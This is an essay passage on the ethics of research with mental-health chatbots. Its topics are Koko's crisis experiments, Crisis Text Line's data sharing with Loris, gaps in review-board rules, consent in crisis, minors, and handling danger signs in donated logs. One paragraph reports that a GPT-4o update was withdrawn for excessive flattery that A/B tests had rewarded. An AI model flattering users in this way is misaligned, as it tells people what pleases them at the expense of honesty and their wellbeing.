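Koko's other study drew less attention, although its participants were in more danger. In August and September 2022, people aged 18 to 25 who posted crisis-related terms on platforms such as Tumblr and Discord were sent to a Koko chatbot. It showed them a privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned research, and asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested risk, software randomly gave them either a crisis hotline number or a one-minute exercise. The exercise had them list triggers, ways of coping and people to contact, and ended with a safety plan and hotline information.

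*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 374 people. Those who did an exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later than those who did not, and were more than twice as likely to report having used the resources they received.

Stony Brook University's IRB classed the work as "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, the psychologist who led the university's team, explained that Koko's staff had designed and run the experiment and that her lab had only analysed data without names. The university therefore did not have to judge whether the experiment was safe for the people in it.

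Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the study "inexcusable". Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute pointed out that nothing protected participants from an interaction that made them feel worse, and asked whether any had later died by suicide. Morris replied that a consent form at that moment would have driven many people away and blocked their access to help. He said Koko had looked at longer-term effects, and that social media platforms usually do no follow-up.

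The design is easier to defend than the lack of review. Both groups received a hotline, which was the usual response, so nobody got less than they would have without the study. But Koko could have shown everyone the hotline first and then asked in one sentence whether they would try something new for research. That would have addressed Morris's worry about access. Some people would still have left, and the results would have described only those who stayed. Nearly every study with consent has this limitation.

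The earlier Koko trial had similar arrangements. Users had accepted terms that let Koko share their posts for research, and Jaroszewski and colleagues describe the random assignment as part of the company's routine quality improvement. Harvard's IRB approved the analysis of the existing anonymous data. The team itself asked how much users should know about experiments on the apps they use, and whether experiments on health apps should have to offer more benefit for the risk than those on, say, financial apps.

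### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Organizations can also use records in ways that users don't expect. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In early 2022, journalists revealed that it had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a for-profit spin-off that sells AI for customer service. The nonprofit had removed identifying details, and its terms of service disclosed the sharing. It owned part of Loris, so the company's success could have helped pay for free counselling. Three days after the report, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement, and a board member, danah boyd, publicly called the sharing wrong.

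Nobody in this case received a different reply, so the main harms were to privacy and trust. Someone who texts a crisis line expects the conversation to be used to help them, and perhaps others in crisis. Few would expect it to be used to improve a shop's customer service, and few people read terms of service in an emergency. If publicity about such sharing deters even a small number of people from texting, the harm could outweigh anything Loris would have earned for the nonprofit.

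US research rules would not have prevented the sharing even at a university, because properly de-identified records fall outside the definition of human-subjects research. Chatbot companies that want to give researchers access to crisis conversations should expect the same reaction if they rely on that definition alone. They would lose some data by asking users about research separately, when they are not in crisis, but users would have a real choice.

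### Why companies can do what universities cannot

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts or funds. Meyer's *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020) counts 16 departments that had signed the current version by late 2019. Historically, between 74 and 90 percent of institutions with federal funding promised the government to apply the rule to all their research, and most others apply it as a matter of policy. A psychologist at one of these institutions therefore usually needs a board's approval even for an unfunded study, while a company without federal research money does not.

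Other laws fill only part of the gap. The FDA requires IRB review for clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds them, but this rule seldom affects general-purpose chatbots. Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state. Grimmelmann and a colleague asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, according to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*. They also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers about how they use data.

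Product testing can also fall outside the legal definition of research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university that compares two warning messages to learn how suicidal people respond to them is doing research, but a company that makes the same comparison to choose a message for its app can call it product improvement, even though the user's experience and risk could be identical. Metcalf and Crawford (2017), in *The emerging ethics divide*, argue that this separation of research from practice came from medicine and does not transfer cleanly to data science.

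According to Meyer's article, 23andMe, Microsoft and Fitbit have voluntarily sent at least some projects to outside review boards. The article also reports that the federal oversight office does little even where the rules apply. The office closed 15 evaluations of institutions in 2016 and one in each of the next two years. Extending the Common Rule to chatbot companies would therefore achieve little without more enforcement.

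A company's own test may also measure the wrong thing. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, A/B tests had suggested that users liked the new version. It was so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' later experiments also preferred flattering responses. An outside reviewer could at least have asked whether OpenAI's test measured anything besides approval.

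### When the company changes the model

Every change of model is a kind of experiment, even if no one plans to learn from it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, and people who had talked to the old model every night were switched to a different one. Users did not choose the date, so outside researchers can compare what happened before and after the change without exposing anyone to a reply they would not otherwise have received.

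A simple comparison can still mislead, because school terms, news stories and holidays also affect distress. It helps to have a second group whose model stayed the same:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Here *A* is the average outcome for people whose model changed, *B* is the average for people whose model did not, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after. If loneliness rises from 40 to 46 points in the first group and from 41 to 44 in the second, the estimated effect is 3 points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is plausible if a company releases the model to randomly chosen users or regions first. The assumption fails if users can pick their model, because those most attached to the old one will keep it. Paying customers had this choice when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them.

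Outsiders could apply the method to a panel of users who answer a short survey every week, or to donated logs that record which model wrote each reply. Public health statistics are much less sensitive. Suppose a country has 10,000 emergency visits for self-harm a week, 5 percent of them by people who use a particular chatbot, and a new model raises those people's risk by 20 percent. The weekly total rises by 100, about as much as it typically varies by chance. After ten weeks the extra 1,000 visits might stand out, if nothing else had changed. An update that lasted only four days would not show up in the statistics.

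Companies could make these comparisons far more useful with little effort by publishing the dates of model changes and which groups of users received them. They could also keep a random minority of users on the old model for a few weeks and report how the two models differed in crisis conversations. This would make the comparison a planned experiment and raise the question of consent again, but users would only receive models the company was already willing to offer.

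### Four routes around full consent

University researchers can legally do some studies without full review or consent. The simplest are studies with no human subjects, such as tests with simulated users. Studies of existing conversations can also qualify if researchers cannot readily identify the users, though a long chat may reveal who someone is even without names.

The second route is exemption from most of the regulation, which is available to studies that fit a listed category. One category covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree beforehand. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect. The Ash audit qualified under another category, which covers existing information.

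In the third case, a board reviews the study but waives consent. It must find that:

- the study carries no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without the identifiers;
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants will receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

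A study of thousands of old logs might meet these conditions if the users who wrote them could no longer be reached. The first condition would be hard to meet in an experiment on replies to suicidal users. In the second, "not practicable" means more than inconvenient. Fear that many people will refuse is not enough unless their refusal would make the study unworkable or its results invalid.

A separate exception for emergency medicine lets researchers test, for example, a treatment for cardiac arrest on unconscious patients without their consent. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and it must be impossible to obtain consent in time. The study must offer participants a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult the community and publicise the study before it starts, and an independent committee must monitor the data.

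The exception to informed consent is for people who cannot consent, and someone who can type to a chatbot can usually answer a question about research. The exception may look promising because a suicidal crisis is life-threatening and evidence on what a chatbot should say is poor, but a researcher who used it for people who might say no would be abusing it.

### How boards classified real studies

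| Study | What the researchers did | Classification | What users agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues (VERA-MH) | Had employees rate simulated conversations | Not human-subjects research | No real users |
| Glasner and colleagues (Sona) | Gave adults a chatbot and followed them for 30 days | Parent study exempt | Consent form |
| Moore and colleagues (donated logs) | Collected real conversations through a survey | Approved by an IRB | Sharing the logs after the events |
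| Jaroszewski and colleagues (Koko, 2017) | Analysed Koko's randomised test | Analysis of existing data approved by an IRB | Terms of service |
| Cohen and colleagues (Koko, 2022) | Analysed Koko's randomised test | Not human-subjects research | Terms of service and privacy policy |

The riskier studies did not receive more review. The log study did not affect what happened to anyone, but its researchers needed approval because they dealt directly with people and their private conversations. The 2022 Koko study randomly assigned people in crisis to different kinds of help, and it received the same classification as a study of simulated users. Boards classify what the university's own researchers do, so the risky part of a study can go unreviewed if a company carries it out.

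Bentley and colleagues explain that the clinicians rated synthetic conversations as part of their ordinary jobs and were not research participants. This follows the regulation, which protects people researchers gather information about, because the ratings were about chatbots. But the clinicians read many conversations about suicide for their employer, and an employee may find it harder to decline than a volunteer.

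Sona's classification is more debatable. The WCG Institutional Review Board, a commercial board, exempted the parent study as a benign behavioural intervention, and the team describes Sona as a wellness tool. But such interventions must be brief, and a month of conversations stretches that term. The team also deliberately recruited people with symptoms for the second group. Glasner and colleagues argue that the screening and calls were standard care and not introduced for research. Participants signed a consent form and had support from clinicians, so they were better protected than "exempt" suggests. A full board might still have questioned the lack of clinicians at weekends.

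### Whether a person in crisis can consent

To consent, a person has to understand the study, see how it applies to them, weigh the options and state a choice. Many suicidal people can do all of this. Emergency departments ask them to consent to treatment every day, and some have joined trials there. Treating everyone with suicidal thoughts as incapable of consent would insult them and shut them out of research that could help people like them.

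The case for caution rests mainly on the second ability. Someone who does not expect to be alive next month may understand that strangers will read their messages but be indifferent to this, then care a great deal after recovering. Someone who is manic may see no risk in anything, and someone with psychosis may think the study is part of a plot. People who are desperate may also agree to whatever seems to lead to help, and a tick box cannot detect any of these problems.

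Researchers can check people's understanding more carefully when a study carries higher stakes. A plain explanation may be enough for an anonymous two-minute survey, but in a trial that changes how a chatbot responds to suicidal thoughts, a clinician should ask the person to explain the study in their own words, or the researchers should seek consent at another time. Terms of service meet neither standard because they are not designed to check whether users understand them.

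### Whether earlier consent still holds

Asking people for consent while they are well avoids many of these problems, and both the trial of replies and the clinic study of bipolar disorder proposed earlier depend on it. The argument for honouring this consent is that the person gave it while thinking clearly, and for exactly the situation that followed. A patient who has been manic before also knows better than any ethics board what an episode is like.

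A person who consents in advance may not foresee the particular crisis they later face, and the chatbot may change after they agree. Someone who consented in January to two possible replies from one model has not obviously consented to those replies from its successor in June. Under the US regulation, research participants can also withdraw at any time, even if they signed up when they were calmer.

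A participant who becomes paranoid may demand that the researchers delete everything. Deleting it at once may lose the data the participant most wanted to contribute, but refusing confirms the participant's fear. A fair solution is to immediately stop collecting new data and sending experimental replies, lock the existing data so that nobody can analyse it, and ask again after the participant recovers. The consent form should describe this procedure. Researchers should also renew consent at regular intervals and after any major change of model.

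### Minors

Research with children normally needs a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. A board can waive the parent's permission if requiring it would not protect the child, as with children who have been abused, provided that they are protected in another way. The board can also waive it under the general waiver for minimal-risk research.

Requiring parental permission would exclude many of the teenagers who matter most to chatbot research, since some confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know. Asking for permission could also reveal a teenager's suicidal thoughts or sexuality to a hostile parent. But a parent may know about an earlier suicide attempt, can watch the child between conversations and can take them to hospital. A researcher who excludes parents takes on some of that responsibility without being with the child.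 The case for waiving permission is fairly strong for anonymous surveys, but a review board should insist on involving a parent or an independent adult who can act in any experiment that changes what a suicidal teenager reads.

Studies on live services have tended not to address whether participants were minors. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, and its paper's only stated inclusion criterion is that people viewed the site in English. In the earlier Koko trial, the company recorded no ages, but a separate survey found that the average user was about 18, so many participants were probably minors. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah lists children among those eligible. The 2022 study included only people aged 18 to 25.

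### When a recent log shows danger

A researcher who opens a donated log may find that the user wrote about a suicide plan the night before. The strongest reason to act is that the researcher may be the only person who knows. In its guidance on studies that ask about suicide, the UCSF IRB says a list of crisis resources is not enough if researchers know who the participant is. It also wants consent forms to explain when the team might have to break confidentiality.

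Researchers who see signs of a crisis in donated chat logs have reasons to hesitate before intervening. Most people who study chat logs are not clinicians, and a message may be fiction, a quotation or a crisis that has passed. An unexpected call or police visit can frighten someone and lead other donors to delete the passages that researchers need. The legal landscape is also unclear, according to *An Intervention Program for Youths*, which describes a programme for young people whose social media posts suggest a risk of suicide.

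Removing names from messages can exempt a study from most of the rules on research with people, but it also prevents anyone from reaching the person who wrote them. A clinician could hold the contact details while the analysts see only the text. If an analyst finds a recent message disclosing a crisis, the clinician can then telephone the person.

How fast the team acts should depend on the date of the log's last message. If the log ended within the past few weeks, software could scan it for signs of danger when the donor uploads it, and a clinician could review within a day anything it flags. False alarms need not overwhelm the clinician, since most of the messages flagged as suicidal in the Stanford-led study were genuine. If the log ended a year ago, a message asking how the donor is now may be enough. Avoiding difficult calls would not justify leaving recent logs unread for months, since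 a scan on the first day could reveal danger while there may still be time to help.
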